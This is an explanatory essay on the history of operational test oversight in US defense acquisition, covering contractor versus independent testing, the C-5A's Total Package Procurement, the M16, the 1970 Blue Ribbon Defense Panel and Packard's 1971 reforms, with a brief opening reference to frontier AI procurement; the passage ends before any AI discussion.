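# Contractor testing and independent operational test oversight in US defense acquisition, and what they imply for frontier AI

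## What is operational testing, and how does it differ from a contractor's tests?

Operational testing is a field trial in which ordinary troops use a military system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions to determine whether typical military users could rely on them in combat. The definition also includes evaluating the results.

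An operational test comes late in a weapon's development, after years of developmental testing by the company that makes the system (the system contractor), the military office that manages its purchase (the program office), or both. In the 1960s the Pentagon often judged new weapons on developmental tests alone. A review panel objected in 1970, and in 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Senate-confirmed civilian, to oversee operational tests. The Pentagon now also buys frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and their developers do most of the testing.

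### Meeting the contract and doing the job

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) distinguishes operational testing from functional or engineering testing, now called developmental testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets the technical specifications in its contract, and both contractors and the military's own developing agencies do it routinely. Operational testing checks whether the system can do what the forces need under the stresses of combat, alongside other equipment, and given the "human skills and frailties" of the people who will use it.

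Development is slow and the enemy adapts in the meantime, so the staff also wanted field tests to match the most likely conditions of use, even where these had moved away from the program's original requirements. They called a system "worse than useless" if it worked perfectly but could not cope with the threat of its day.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Management Guide* (2005), a textbook for the Pentagon's own buyers, illustrates the same distinction with an old story about the Army's first airplane. The 1908 contract with the Wright brothers called for a machine that could lift two men with a combined weight of 350 pounds, carry fuel for 125 miles and fly at 40 miles an hour in still air. The Wrights demonstrated all of this. The Army then shipped the airplane to Texas, where Captain Benjamin Foulois had orders to teach himself to fly it. He soon found problems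 that the contract's performance terms did not cover. The airplane had no seat, and hard landings threw him off. He bolted on a tractor seat, still fell out now and then, and finally strapped himself in with his uniform belt.

The program manager runs a developmental test under controlled conditions, with experienced operators and usually one system against one target. An independent agency runs the operational test, which sets many systems against many opponents and gives the equipment to troops who have only recently learned to use it. Benson (1991) writes in *An Introduction to Operational Testing and AFOTEC*, a handbook for the Air Force's test center, that typical operators and maintenance crews replace test pilots and contractor technicians in operational tests.

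Laboratory tests are better for finding out why a receiver fails, because an engineer can change one condition at a time. The cause is harder to isolate in the field, where many things can go wrong at once.

### Effectiveness and suitability

The evaluators of an operational test must judge a system's operational effectiveness and its operational suitability. Effectiveness is how well the system accomplishes its mission when typical users operate it in the expected conditions and against the expected threat. Suitability is how well the forces can keep it in use, and it covers factors such as reliability, maintenance, transport, safety, staffing and training. A missile that hits its targets may be effective but unsuitable if half the stock will not start after a month in damp storage.

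The 2005 guide defined effectiveness as a property of the system when used by representative personnel. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction now governing these tests, defines it by what "the unit equipped with the system" can do. The change matters for anything that works only as part of a network, because a radio can work very well without making the company that carries it more effective.

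### One radio, from contract to full production

Suppose the Army wants 50,000 new backpack radios. This example follows the standard steps for a major defense acquisition program, which is one that exceeds a cost threshold set by law or that officials have designated as major.

The program office writes the specification and hires a contractor to build the radio. Its program manager answers for cost, schedule and performance. The specification requires the radio to deliver 98 percent of test messages over ten kilometers of open ground, run for twelve hours on a battery, resist a jammer the enemy is known to own, and go 300 hours between failures, where a "failure" means a broken part. The official who approves development also sets the size of the first production run.

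The contractor runs most developmental tests, and the government pays for them through the program's budget. The 2005 guide advises program offices to write contracts that let government staff watch the tests and see the company's internal data. The program office reads the results first and can approve or reject the contractor's test documents. It should pass the reports to the service operational test agency, the body in each military service that will later run the field test. Government testers may repeat some of the work, and the radio passes every test.

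**Low-rate initial production** is a small first run, made as a compromise between testing early and testing finished equipment. A realistic field test needs radios like those the troops will get, so a factory has to make some before anyone knows whether they are worth making. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff had noted the common complaint that, by the time enough finished systems existed to test, the results came too late to influence the purchase. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the run should be the minimum needed to supply articles for operational tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly rise to the full rate, though ships and satellites follow a different rule. If the run exceeds 10 percent of the planned total, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress the reasons. The Army orders 4,000 radios, or 8 percent of the planned total. The program pays for them, and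 further tests check the factory's output against the contract.

The service's operational test agency then runs the operational test. The Army's agency is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which reports to the Army's Vice Chief of Staff, not to the program manager. The Department of Defense's instruction requires production-representative equipment, trained operators, realistic threats and a trial of the whole chain of systems the radio depends on. The contractor's employees may take part only in work they would also do in wartime.

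Operational testing is less independent in its funding than in its management. Under the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter, the required tests are paid for from the funds for the system being tested, but the services divide the costs differently. According to the sixth edition of the Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide*, the Army's operational testers budget for the support of most tests themselves, and the system's sponsors usually pay only for tests outside the normal cycle.

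The program office receives the agency's report but has no power to approve it. The Director analyzes the results separately and reports to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees. Congress must get the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments.

A senior acquisition official makes the full production decision, which is whether to buy the other 46,000 radios. Under the U.S. Code, the official cannot make a final decision to go beyond the low-rate run until the congressional committees have the Director's report. The report does not have to be favorable, so the department may lawfully buy a radio that did badly.

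The 79 major programs covered in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, take an average of about 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. Many systems take other routes. Smaller purchases fall outside the strictest rules, and Congress added a wider exception in December 2025. Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, requires the Secretary to create an alternative pathway without the mandatory initial operational test. This pathway covers programs the Secretary designates, as well as new programs for software and certain related hardware.

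### Two true reports about the same radio

In an operational test, an infantry company might take twenty of the radios into the field for three days. The soldiers might be working in the rain after sleeping four hours in the last thirty, while an opposing force jams the radios with a device that came into service two years after the Army signed the contract.

The company sends 200 urgent messages, and 118 of them, or 59 percent, arrive in time. The testers trace 40 of the failures to jamming. Another 27 fail because a tired operator has selected the wrong channel, a mistake that takes six button presses to correct in gloves. The remaining 15 fail because the radio at one end is dead.

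The same three days of testing give two correct reliability figures, depending on which failures are counted. Twenty radios running for 72 hours make 1,440 radio-hours. Four radios broke a part in that time, or one failure every 360 radio-hours, which is better than the contract's 300. But on 32 other occasions an undamaged radio stopped working because of mud in a connector, a flat battery or lost settings. Counting those as well gives one failure every 40 radio-hours.

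The contractor and the program office both reported honestly. The contractor's engineers measured 98 percent delivery over open ground, with fresh batteries and an operator who had set up the radio hundreds of times. The program office checked the results against the specification, which was reasonable when it was written, and found that they matched. Even so, an evaluator would have good grounds to call the radio ineffective against the current jammer, and unsuitable for infantry until someone redesigns the connector and the channel menu.

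Even an honest test involves many choices, such as which jammer to switch on, how much sleep the soldiers get and whether a muddy connector counts as a failure. The people with a say in those choices have different stakes in the result.

### Who gains and who loses from a bad result

The contractor has delivered 4,000 radios and hopes to sell 46,000 more, or 92 percent of the total order. A bad field test can delay or reduce those sales, or force an expensive redesign. The company has a strong reason to look for faults early and in private, when they are cheap to fix, but less reason to want a severe test once the customer is watching.

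The program office wants a radio that works, but it also has to meet a budget and a deadline. The 2005 guide warns managers not to shorten the operational test to meet a decision date, not to let the test program absorb every budget cut, and not to set schedules so hopeful that a single retest would derail them. These warnings suggest that managers are tempted to do such things. GAO traces part of the problem to the start of programs, which often rest on optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in testing. A bad result then casts doubt on those assumptions as well as on the radio, and the program manager has to explain the extra cost and delay.

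Reporting a bad result is ordinary work for the service operational test agency. Its staff are not responsible for the radio's schedule, and their reputation suffers more if they miss a defect that later turns up in combat. But their independence is limited. Benson describes the Air Force's center as separate from the organizations that develop, buy and use the equipment, yet its commander reports to the Air Force's chief of staff, who leads the service that wants the weapon. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff found considerable resistance to independent testers within the services. They also quoted a warning from the President's science advisers that money for tests often competes with money for new equipment within a service.

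The Secretary of Defense has to choose between programs whose backers all praise them. The panel's staff described decisions made amid claims and counterclaims, often with almost no hard data. A credible bad test result is valuable to a Secretary making such a choice. It is less welcome when the Secretary has already defended the radio before Congress, or when the old radios are wearing out and there is nothing else to buy.

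Congress pays for the radio but cannot test it, so its committees depend on what the department sends them. This is why they benefit from receiving the Director's report in exactly the form the Secretary received. Individual members may see things differently if the factory is in their district. Soldiers have the most to lose if the radio fails. They use it in the operational test but have no vote on whether to buy it.

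## Why did contractors test their own weapons in the 1960s?

Contractors tested their own weapons in the 1960s because they had the engineers, the test stands and the first examples of the hardware, and because they had to show that a product met its specification. Contractors still do this work today, but the Pentagon relied more on their results then. The Air Force's reliance grew after 1957, when it gave up its independent test command, and again in 1965, when it began to buy aircraft under a contract that made the seller guarantee their performance.

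### Category I, II and III tests

The Air Force sorted the tests of a new system into three categories, which the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff described in 1970.

**Category I** tests covered individual components and subsystems, and occasionally a whole system. The contractor ran them, usually in its own facilities, although Air Force staff took part and had formal control. When a part failed, the contractor redesigned it and tested it again. The tests did little or nothing to simulate combat conditions.

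**Category II** tests combined the subsystems into a complete system, as close to its final form as the stage of development allowed. The Air Force Systems Command, which developed the service's weapons, directed these tests. The regulations called for military crews formally trained on the system to operate and maintain it, with the contractor only participating. The panel's staff found that the contractor was still heavily involved and that the tests were seldom operational.

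The command that would use the weapon, such as the Tactical Air Command for a fighter, ran the **Category III** tests. It tested equipment with production parts in near-operational conditions, using people with skills the force could realistically supply. The staff considered these the first Air Force tests that could properly be called operational. The command then ran further trials to develop tactics and catch problems that earlier tests had missed.

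Air Force weapons went through a good deal of government testing, some of it by the commands that would use them in war. But none of the testers was independent, since even these commands were often waiting for the weapons they tested. They also lacked the staff and facilities to test well, and their reports passed through several layers of command before reaching the Chief of Staff.

### How the Air Force lost its independent testers

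The Air Force once had an independent evaluator, the Air Proving Ground Command, which reported directly to the Chief of Staff. It was based at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and grew out of a proving ground that the Army Air Corps opened there in 1941. People with operational experience ran its tests in conditions as close to combat as they could simulate, sometimes with crews and equipment borrowed from the using commands. Where they could, they also worked out tactics for the new equipment during the tests.

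The commands that used the equipment did not always welcome the results. They thought they could better judge it in the setting where they would use it. The proving ground's supporters replied that the proving ground was better at producing measurements, which senior officers needed to make decisions.

As the proving ground succeeded, it grew large and expensive, and it became slower to respond to the developers, the using commands and the Chief of Staff. This made it vulnerable to cuts when the Air Force had to reduce its budget in 1957. Late that year, headquarters decided to put what remained of the proving ground under the service's research and development command, whose products the proving ground had been testing. In 1958 the using commands took over planning, funding and running operational tests.

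According to the panel's staff, the proving ground quickly lost its ability to do effective operational testing once it reported to the developer. The using commands nominally took over the work, but they had to pay for tests out of their general operating funds, and no rule required them to set money aside. The staff had "little doubt" that some of the Air Force's problems on entering Vietnam came from its failure to run certain tests in the years just before.

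Nobody can be certain what the missing tests would have found, but later events at Eglin support the staff's view that the Air Force had lost something it needed. During the war, the center that replaced the proving ground had to help with many Category III tests, even though its official job was now development, because no other Air Force facility could collect the necessary measurements. The testers had to give up some realism because Eglin no longer had enough airspace and land for combat-style flying against a believable enemy.

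There were attempts to bring the old command back. By 1970 the Air Force generally believed that the command had worked well and probably could again, but that the service could not afford it. The Navy's independent test force survived, though it had never had more than a small fraction of Eglin's resources.

Some independent tests still took place. In 1967 and 1968 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which worked for the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tested the M-16 rifle in simulated combat in Panama. The panel's staff praised the work. But the group usually organized such tests only after a major problem had developed, and the Army already had the rifle by then.

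### One competition and one contract

Robert Charles, an Assistant Secretary of the Air Force, worried more about how the government bought weapons than how it tested them. His reasoning appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Total Package Procurement Concept* (1966), a paper he commissioned from Robert Turtle, who had worked on the purchase of the C-5A transport aircraft.

Companies usually competed only for the development contract, which was often about 20 percent of what the government would eventually spend. The winner then had no rival for production, spare parts and support, because bringing in another company would have taken too much time and money. The paper compares this to judging a mile-long horse race on the first quarter mile. Bidders therefore had good reason to promise too much and charge too little at the start, a practice known as "buying in", and recover the money later.

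The paper puts much of the blame on the government. Officials asked for estimates instead of binding promises, so a cautious bidder could expect to lose to a bolder one. They also set production profit as a percentage of expected cost, so a design that was expensive to build could earn its maker more.

Charles's answer was **Total Package Procurement**. The government would hold one competition at the start, covering development, production and as much of the later support as possible. It would then write the winner's promises on price, performance and delivery into a single contract. A company that had already committed to a production price would have a strong reason to design something cheap to build and easy to maintain.

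The Air Force first used the method for the C-5A, a transport designed to carry outsized cargo over long distances. Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed competed to build the airframe, and General Electric and Pratt & Whitney competed to build the engines. Evaluation teams spent 132,000 hours on proposals totaling some 240,000 pages. Each company signed a complete contract before the Air Force announced its choice on September 30, 1965. Lockheed won the airframe contract and General Electric won the engine contract.

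The contracts covered development and enough production for 57 aircraft, with a priced option for 58 more. The target profit was 10 percent of the target cost, and the government would pay no more than 130 percent of the target cost in total.

Suppose the target cost of Lockheed's work was $100 million. If Lockheed met the target, the government would pay $110 million. If the work cost $110 million, the government would bear 70 percent of the overrun and Lockheed 30 percent, so Lockheed's profit would fall from $10 million to $7 million. At a cost of about $129 million, the price would reach its ceiling of $130 million, and Lockheed would pay all further costs.

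Another clause weakened this discipline. If the production costs of the first 57 aircraft differed greatly from the targets, the prices of the optional aircraft could change too, so an overrun on the first 57 could make the optional aircraft more expensive for the government. The paper describes these adjustments as limited, and too small to let a company "get well", the industry's term for recovering its losses on later work.

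### What the guarantee covered

Government contracts had long relied on inspection at delivery. Once officials accepted an item, the government had little recourse unless it later found a hidden defect or fraud. But inspectors could not easily tell whether a complicated aircraft met its contract until crews had used it in service.

The C-5A contracts therefore included a **correction-of-deficiencies clause**, which gave the Air Force time to operate the equipment before its right to complain ran out. Under the arrangement the paper recommends, discovering a defect leads to a formal notice and a proposal for fixing it. The government can then order a full correction, a partial one or none, and it pays a lower price if it accepts less than a full correction.

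The cost of correcting a defect under this clause counted as a contract cost, so the government and Lockheed shared it under the usual formula. If Lockheed was already over its target but still below the ceiling, the government would pay $700,000 of a $1 million repair.

The contract also dealt with disputes over blame. If an aircraft performed badly, Lockheed might blame the engines and General Electric might blame the airframe, leaving the Air Force to work out who was right. Lockheed agreed to answer to the government for faults in the whole aircraft, as long as it had approved the engine's specifications and the engine had met them. The two companies would then divide the repair costs under a private agreement.

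### Which tests did the government keep?

A buyer with a guarantee on an aircraft may see little point in repeating the seller's tests. The seller has to correct any shortfall and bear part of the cost, so it has a reason to look for faults first. Repeating the tests would also take the buyer time and money. If the buyer also starts approving design decisions, the seller can blame the buyer if one turns out badly.

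The U.S. Air Force paper used similar reasoning to suggest that firm commitments reduced the need for detailed government control, and perhaps for detailed technical evaluation of the competing designs. The Logistics Management Institute's *Total Package Procurement Concept, Synthesis of Findings* (1967), a study for the Department of Defense, recommended that the government "disengage" from contractors. Officials would keep watching a program but stop approving each step. The C-5A's program office adopted this policy and dropped government approval of subcontractors and of preliminary and final designs.

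Neither document proposed an end to government testing, and the C-5A papers show a division of the work:

- **Development tests:** The Air Force decided what data it needed. The companies proposed the most economical plan for supplying the data, including the timing of the tests and the hardware for them.
- **Category II tests:** These stayed in the program, and the contractors had to supply spare parts and maintenance until they ended. Air Force regulations put the Systems Command in charge of them.
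- **Tests in service:** The deficiency clause gave the Air Force an opportunity to test and inspect the equipment in its operational environment after delivery. The regulations also gave Category III to the using command.

The government thus kept important tests, but the contractors had a large say in designing the early ones. The most realistic tests would come after the Air Force had signed a contract for 57 aircraft.

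The guarantee depended on testing, because the Air Force could not demand the correction of a fault it had not found. According to the paper, promises about performance were worth little without adequate tests and a way to make corrections.

The guarantee also covered only what the contract specified, because the deficiency clause, as the Logistics Management Institute noted, created no performance requirements of its own. Under a clause like the C-5A's, the maker of the imaginary Army radio would not have had to fix the radio's weakness against the newer jammer.

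In the RAND study *Innovation and Product Quality Under the Total Package Procurement Concept*, Glennan (1966) looked at how a company might behave under such a contract. Once the company had committed to a price, it could increase its profit by becoming more efficient, getting the contract changed, or delivering deficient equipment. It would be tempted to lower quality to the minimum the customer would accept, although concern for its reputation and future orders might hold it back.

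The Air Force tried to discourage unnecessary changes by making them less profitable. After changes to the airframe contract had added more than 3 percent to the original target cost, Lockheed could earn no more than 2 percent profit on most further changes. This protected the budget, but it also meant that Lockheed would have little financial reason to welcome a change if a field test showed that the original requirement was out of date.

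### The case for relying on contractors

There was a good case for contractor testing, at least in the early stages. Engineers who have designed a part usually know where it is likely to fail, and they can change it quickly when it does. Early tests could also reduce the risk of a large contract. The C-5A needed engines well beyond the state of the art, so the Air Force paid for several years of work on engine components and demonstrator engines. By the time the companies had to make firm promises, they could identify and assess the main technical difficulties.

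Close supervision was expensive too. One company in the C-5A competition told the Logistics Management Institute that the required management reports added 6 to 10 percent to the cost. Many contractors felt that if they carried more of the financial risk, they should have more authority over the work.

Time was another consideration. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff interviewed about 60 people with testing experience, and most thought it too costly to finish testing a major system before ordering any production models. The staff used the Navy's F-4 fighter as an example. Its basic design dated from 1953, and its replacement, the F-14, was due to finish operational testing in about 1975. If the Navy waited for those tests and the F-14 failed them, another replacement would take at least seven more years, by which time the F-4 design would be 29 years old.

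These are good reasons to let contractors run developmental tests and to build some aircraft before operational testing is complete. They are much weaker reasons to rely on the contractor's results when deciding whether a weapon is fit for combat. A company can know a design well without being impartial about it, and the Air Force could not learn whether the aircraft worked from Lockheed's promise to take responsibility for the whole aircraft.

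### What happened to the C-5A

In May 1966, the U.S. Air Force paper called the use of Total Package Procurement on the C-5A, on balance, "an unqualified success". The aircraft did not fly until 1968, so the paper's evidence came from the competition, which had produced firm prices for a program worth about $2 billion, or $3 billion with the options.

Those prices did not hold. In November 1968 A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost official, told a congressional committee that the program could cost about $2 billion more than planned. The Air Force eventually bought 81 aircraft instead of 115. The most serious technical fault was in the wings, which cracked during structural tests on the ground. The Air Force had to limit the aircraft's loads and later paid for new wings across the fleet.

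Developmental tests are meant to find faults like a weak wing, and they did find this one, so the wing failure does not show that a field trial with ordinary crews would have saved the program. But production was already under way when the tests found the weakness, and the government had to pay for the repair despite the guarantee.

Fox (2011), in *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009*, also lists the F-111 and F-14A aircraft as Total Package programs and reports large cost overruns on both. His list is broader than the one used at the time, since the Air Force regarded the C-5A as the first Total Package program. The Logistics Management Institute studied four others: an attack missile, a Navy cargo ship, the A-7A attack aircraft and a set of electronics for Army helicopters. It found the method promising, citing savings and more competition, but advised against it where technology or military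 needs were changing quickly. It made this early judgment less than two years after the C-5A award, relying largely on interviews and contract documents.

Performance problems extended well beyond these programs. Fox quotes a 1968 speech in which Charles himself said that a review of six recent contracts had found equipment delivering less than 86 percent of the technical performance its makers had proposed. A year later Richard Stubbing, a federal budget analyst, told Congress that of eleven major weapon systems begun in the 1960s, only two had electronics that met their standards, and six had electronics that achieved 25 percent or less of the required performance. Both sets of figures show that the companies' promises were an unreliable guide to what the forces would receive, though they don't show how much of the shortfall independent tests would have caught.

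Fox gives two reasons why Total Package Procurement failed. The services made or allowed so many changes to the contracts that it became hard to hold anyone responsible for the extra cost. They were also unwilling to accept the delay of switching contractors, so they chose not to enforce most of the fixed-price terms. He writes that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, abandoned the method in 1966. The services kept using it after that, since the Logistics Management Institute reported in June 1967 that they were starting many more programs of this kind.

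## What did the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel change in 1970?

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel could only advise. President Nixon and his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, appointed it in July 1969 and gave it a year to study how the Pentagon was organized and how it bought weapons. Gilbert Fitzhugh chaired it, and Nixon chose members who mostly knew little about the department because he wanted a fresh look. The panel and its staff argued for independent operational testing. David Packard, Laird's deputy, acted on much of their advice in 1971, and by 1974 the Navy, Army and Air Force each had a test agency separate from the commands that developed weapons.

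### How the staff studied testing

The study of operational testing came from a task group of four consultants on the panel's staff and seven people on loan from the services. The group's leader, Lawrence Starkey, did not ask members to agree on the conclusions, because he thought that would be unfair to those whose services disputed many of the issues. The panel printed the study as an appendix, with a notice that it did not necessarily endorse the contents.

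The group wrote ten case histories of weapons and tests, two of them classified. It also visited test ranges and looked at how General Motors and two airlines tested what they made or bought. It found that the airlines would buy a slightly larger version of a familiar aircraft before the first one was built, but would not commit to something as new as a supersonic transport until prototypes had done well in operational tests.

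The group interviewed more than 60 people, and a large majority of those from the services saw no need for major change. They feared that moving the main responsibility for testing to the Secretary's office would slow decisions and leave them to people too far from the work. Most could accept an office there that set general policy and helped find money, but almost nobody wanted it to direct tests. Several people, mainly from outside the services, wanted much more.

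The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff largely sided with the outsiders. Most of the satisfied witnesses worked for the organizations under review, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the testing was sound. But the staff based its own view largely on case histories and informed judgment rather than a common measure of how good each service's tests were.

### What the staff found

The staff described a "disturbing (and apparently increasing) tendency" to accept developmental test results as evidence of operational capability. They judged the quality of operational testing "very uneven". Even when test data existed, testers had often controlled conditions too loosely for anyone to compare weapons.

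The Defense Department did little to oversee the services' operational testing. Since 1966 its research and engineering directorate had included an office for operational testing, with five officers and two clerks. None of the many service people interviewed mentioned receiving help or guidance from this office, and some of the services' test agencies did not know it existed. Nobody in the department could say how much the department spent on operational tests.

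Tests that involved more than one service went worse. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, set up a task force to study how well aircraft could fly missions at low altitude. They closed it in 1968, after it had spent about $80 million and produced very little, although some people argued that useful results were close. That April the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked the chiefs to consider a small permanent agency for joint tests. They replied in May that the department did not need one.

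The staff thought operational tests would rarely finish in time for a yes-or-no decision on production unless the Pentagon radically changed the way it bought major systems. So they did not conclude that every weapon should pass one first. The results could still influence how many weapons to buy, how to use them and what to develop next.

### Three services, three arrangements

The Navy had an independent test force of about 1,400 people that reported directly to the Chief of Naval Operations. Its officers came from recent operational assignments and usually went back to them after about two years. The staff considered the Navy "probably the most logically organized" service for objective testing, because no intermediate office with interests to protect could delay a report. They were less impressed by the reports' contents, because the force relied on the collective judgment of experienced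 officers and took too few measurements. As a result, analysts in the Secretary's office found its results very hard to use.

Even an independent test force could start testing late. The Navy's A-6 attack aircraft reached a fleet squadron in November 1963, but the test force did not receive one for operational testing until March 1965 because the Navy lacked the spare parts and support equipment for another site. Shortly afterward, the squadron took its aircraft to war in Southeast Asia. The A-6 still performed very well in combat, and the staff estimated that waiting for the tests before starting full production would have kept it out of the war until sometime between 1968 and 1970.

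The Army's testers worked for the Army Materiel Command, which developed the equipment. The Army maintained that the testers' integrity kept them objective and that they were placed under the command for administrative convenience. It reviewed the arrangement in 1966 and 1969 and kept it both times. The panel's staff objected that, whatever the safeguards, test results should not have to go through the developer to reach the people making the decision.

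The Sheridan, a light armored vehicle that could swim and drop by parachute, fits that argument poorly. The Army's testers found 98 deficiencies, meaning faults that would normally disable the vehicle, and 126 lesser shortcomings. They reported that the Sheridan was unsuitable until they were fixed. But the Army had approved limited production and awarded a multi-year contract while the test was still running. When the testers received five early production vehicles in late 1966, they found that 45 of the 98 deficiencies remained and discovered 114 new ones.

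The staff thought critics could more fairly accuse the Army of testing the Sheridan too much than too little. Testers working under the developer had found the faults and reported them plainly, but the Army had committed itself before senior officials gave the results enough attention. An independent agency might have brought the results to their attention sooner, but only if the Army had been willing to wait for the test to end.

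The Army took a similar risk with the Pershing missile when it approved limited production in July 1961, more than two years before the main Army tests began. The program succeeded, and the staff credited this to extensive design tests, adequate funding, competent managers and constant contact between the developers, the contractor and the users.

The Air Force left operational testing to the poorly equipped commands that would use the weapons, and the staff found considerable evidence that those commands gave it low priority. The Military Airlift Command tested the C-141 transport from April 1965 to July 1966, using the roughly 122 aircraft it already had. These tests and the development tests before them identified 760 problems and led to 140 engineering changes, but the command's tests did not influence the decision to buy the aircraft.

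The staff concluded from these comparisons that operational testing worked best when the testers reported directly to the head of the service and were independent of both developer and user. The evidence supports the conclusion about reporting lines more strongly than it supports a claim that independent testers produce better data. The staff considered the Army's program of controlled field experiments in California the most innovative work. A separate command ran these for both developers and users, but the staff worried that a growing preoccupation with instruments was making the experiments less realistic.

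### The M16 rifle

Government agencies had tested the M16 several times before it began to fail in combat. Eugene Stoner designed the rifle in 1957 as the AR-15. In Army trials the following year, the standard M14 malfunctioned more than two and a half times as often as the AR-15. Vietnamese soldiers tried 1,000 AR-15s between 1962 and 1964 and were enthusiastic, but they saw little sustained fighting at close range in those years. The Air Force also bought some, generally for guard duty, where a jam was less likely to be fatal.

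These favorable results came from a different version of the rifle, fired under easier conditions. According to the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff, the Army also skipped the usual design competition and its long comparative tests. The Army placed its first large order, for 104,000 rifles, in 1964.

Much of the later trouble came from gunpowder. Stoner had designed the rifle around one type, but factories had to reject many mass-produced batches because they created too much pressure in the chamber. The Army also had a policy of using two sources of supply, so it introduced a second type, called ball powder, which left more residue in the rifle. Ball powder also drove the mechanism at more than 1,000 cycles a minute instead of the normal 650 to 850, so parts wore out quickly and spent cartridges failed to eject. In 1965 more than half of the new rifles exceeded the permitted rate when fired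 with ball powder.

The Army needed rifles urgently in Vietnam, so it let Colt, the manufacturer, use the original powder in the acceptance tests. But it continued to issue troops cartridges loaded with either powder, so a rifle could pass its test and then jam with the ammunition soldiers were issued.

Engineers first tried to fix the rifle by modifying the buffer, which absorbs the bolt's recoil, to slow the mechanism down, but the rifle then malfunctioned with the original powder. Meanwhile, many soldiers had too little cleaning equipment, and without a ramrod they could not clear a cartridge case stuck in the chamber. Some units tried lubricants that caused further jams and corrosion.

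Reports of M16 malfunctions multiplied after 1964, along with allegations that the failures had caused deaths, and Congress investigated in 1967. By the end of that year the Army had bought 996,157 rifles, including those for other services. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's test in Panama, which used Marine riflemen, confirmed that performance varied with the powder and each rifle's modifications. The staff credited congressional attention and the Pentagon's investigations together for the improved M16.

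Different agencies had bought small batches of M16s and tested them separately, sometimes under poorly qualified supervisors. Nobody had the job of testing the rifle, powder and cleaning kit together each time one of them changed. An independent agency with that job would probably have caught the powder problem, since it showed up as soon as anyone fired the production rifles with ball powder. But independence would have helped little if the agency had tested the rifles only with the original powder, as Colt did.

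### What did the panel itself recommend?

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) gave only a few pages to operational testing. Those pages follow the staff's analysis closely, but the summary is blunter, calling operational testing "too infrequent, poorly designed and executed, and generally inadequate". The panel considered developmental testing generally well understood and faithfully carried out. In its view, the most glaring deficiency in operational testing was that no organization above the services was responsible for it as a whole.

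The panel and its staff proposed different remedies. The staff wanted a civilian-led group of up to about 40 professionals, reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. It would have its own budget, review test plans and make sure the results reached the people who needed them, but other organizations would still run the tests. The staff also suggested that the department consider a larger Defense Test Agency.

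The panel went further and firmly recommended creating a Defense Test Agency. It wanted to divide the whole department among three deputy secretaries, one of them responsible for evaluation, including testing, audits, and cost analysis. An assistant secretary under this deputy would set test policy. The Defense Test Agency would review test designs, monitor tests, and run some itself, especially for weapons involving more than one service. The panel also wanted a separate category for testing in the department's internal budget.

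The panel's advice on buying weapons would also have changed testing. It recommended banning Total Package Procurement and, as a general rule, delaying production until prototypes had succeeded. Its three numbered recommendations on testing did not include creating independent test agencies in the services. That advice came from the staff, who wanted the Secretary to tell the services that such agencies should report to the service chiefs, the civilian service secretaries or both.

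### Packard's three memoranda

Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, had started to change how the Pentagon bought weapons before the panel reported. Fredrickson (2020) writes in *The Laird-Packard Way* that Packard blamed the department's troubled programs on overcomplicated designs, poor management, and too much overlap between development and production. In 1969 and 1970 he began to withhold production commitments on one program after another, an approach known as "fly before you buy". He issued general guidance on buying weapons in May 1970, two months before the panel's report, so the panel deserves only part of the credit for the wider reform.

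The changes to operational testing owe more to the panel and its staff. Hutchison (2014) traces them in *The Original Director for Test and Evaluation* through three memoranda that Packard signed in 1971. The first, dated February 11, ordered each service to separate its operational testers from its developing command and have them report directly to the service chief. Packard wanted the new structure in place by June 30. He also ordered more joint tests and created a Deputy Director for Test and Evaluation in the Secretary's office, who would approve the services' test plans and assess their results.

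The second memorandum, in April, gave the Deputy Director a part in production decisions. Before senior officials met to decide whether to produce a major weapon, the services had to submit their assessment of the test results, and the Deputy Director would make his own recommendation at the meeting. In August, Packard added that the Deputy Director should also report to him personally. At earlier stages of a program, the Deputy Director would also say whether the planned tests addressed the right problems.

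### Where did Packard put the new office?

Packard put the Deputy Director inside the Directorate of Defense Research and Engineering. The panel's staff had specifically ruled out that directorate because the office had to be separate from the developer. They had also seen the 1966 test office prove ineffective in the same directorate. Hutchison notes that the directorate's head was then the Pentagon's chief acquisition official, so the new Deputy Director would be judging programs his own superior was responsible for.

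Hutchison records no reason for Packard's choice. One plausible explanation, inferred from the circumstances, is speed. The directorate already had a test office to build on, and a new deputy director could start work within months, while the panel's plan meant reorganizing the top of the department.

Packard did give the new office far more authority than the old one. Its first head was Alfred Starbird, a retired Army lieutenant general who had direct access to Packard. Congress gave the office its own appropriation of $27 million for fiscal year 1973, and the department issued its first directive on testing in January 1973.

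Hutchison, himself a senior official for developmental testing, considers the result almost exactly what the panel recommended. That somewhat overstates the match, because the panel had wanted testing under a deputy secretary with no responsibility for development. He also doubts that Starbird or his successors felt any conflict of interest. They may not have, but the staff objected to the reporting line, regardless of who held the job. The arrangement lasted until Congress created the independent Director in 1983.

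### What Congress and its auditors saw

In November 1971, Congress used the military procurement authorization, Public Law 92-156, to require the Secretary of Defense to report each year on the operational testing of weapons for which the department was requesting procurement money. Congress would see some evidence before it voted, but the law did not prevent the department from buying a weapon that had not finished its tests or had done badly in them.

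GAO's *The Importance of Testing and Evaluation in the Acquisition Process*, published in August 1972, gives an idea of where the reforms started. The auditors examined 13 weapon systems estimated to cost more than $46 billion in total. They did their fieldwork between February and July 1971, while Packard was issuing his first orders, and warned that the cases did not fully reflect the new policies.

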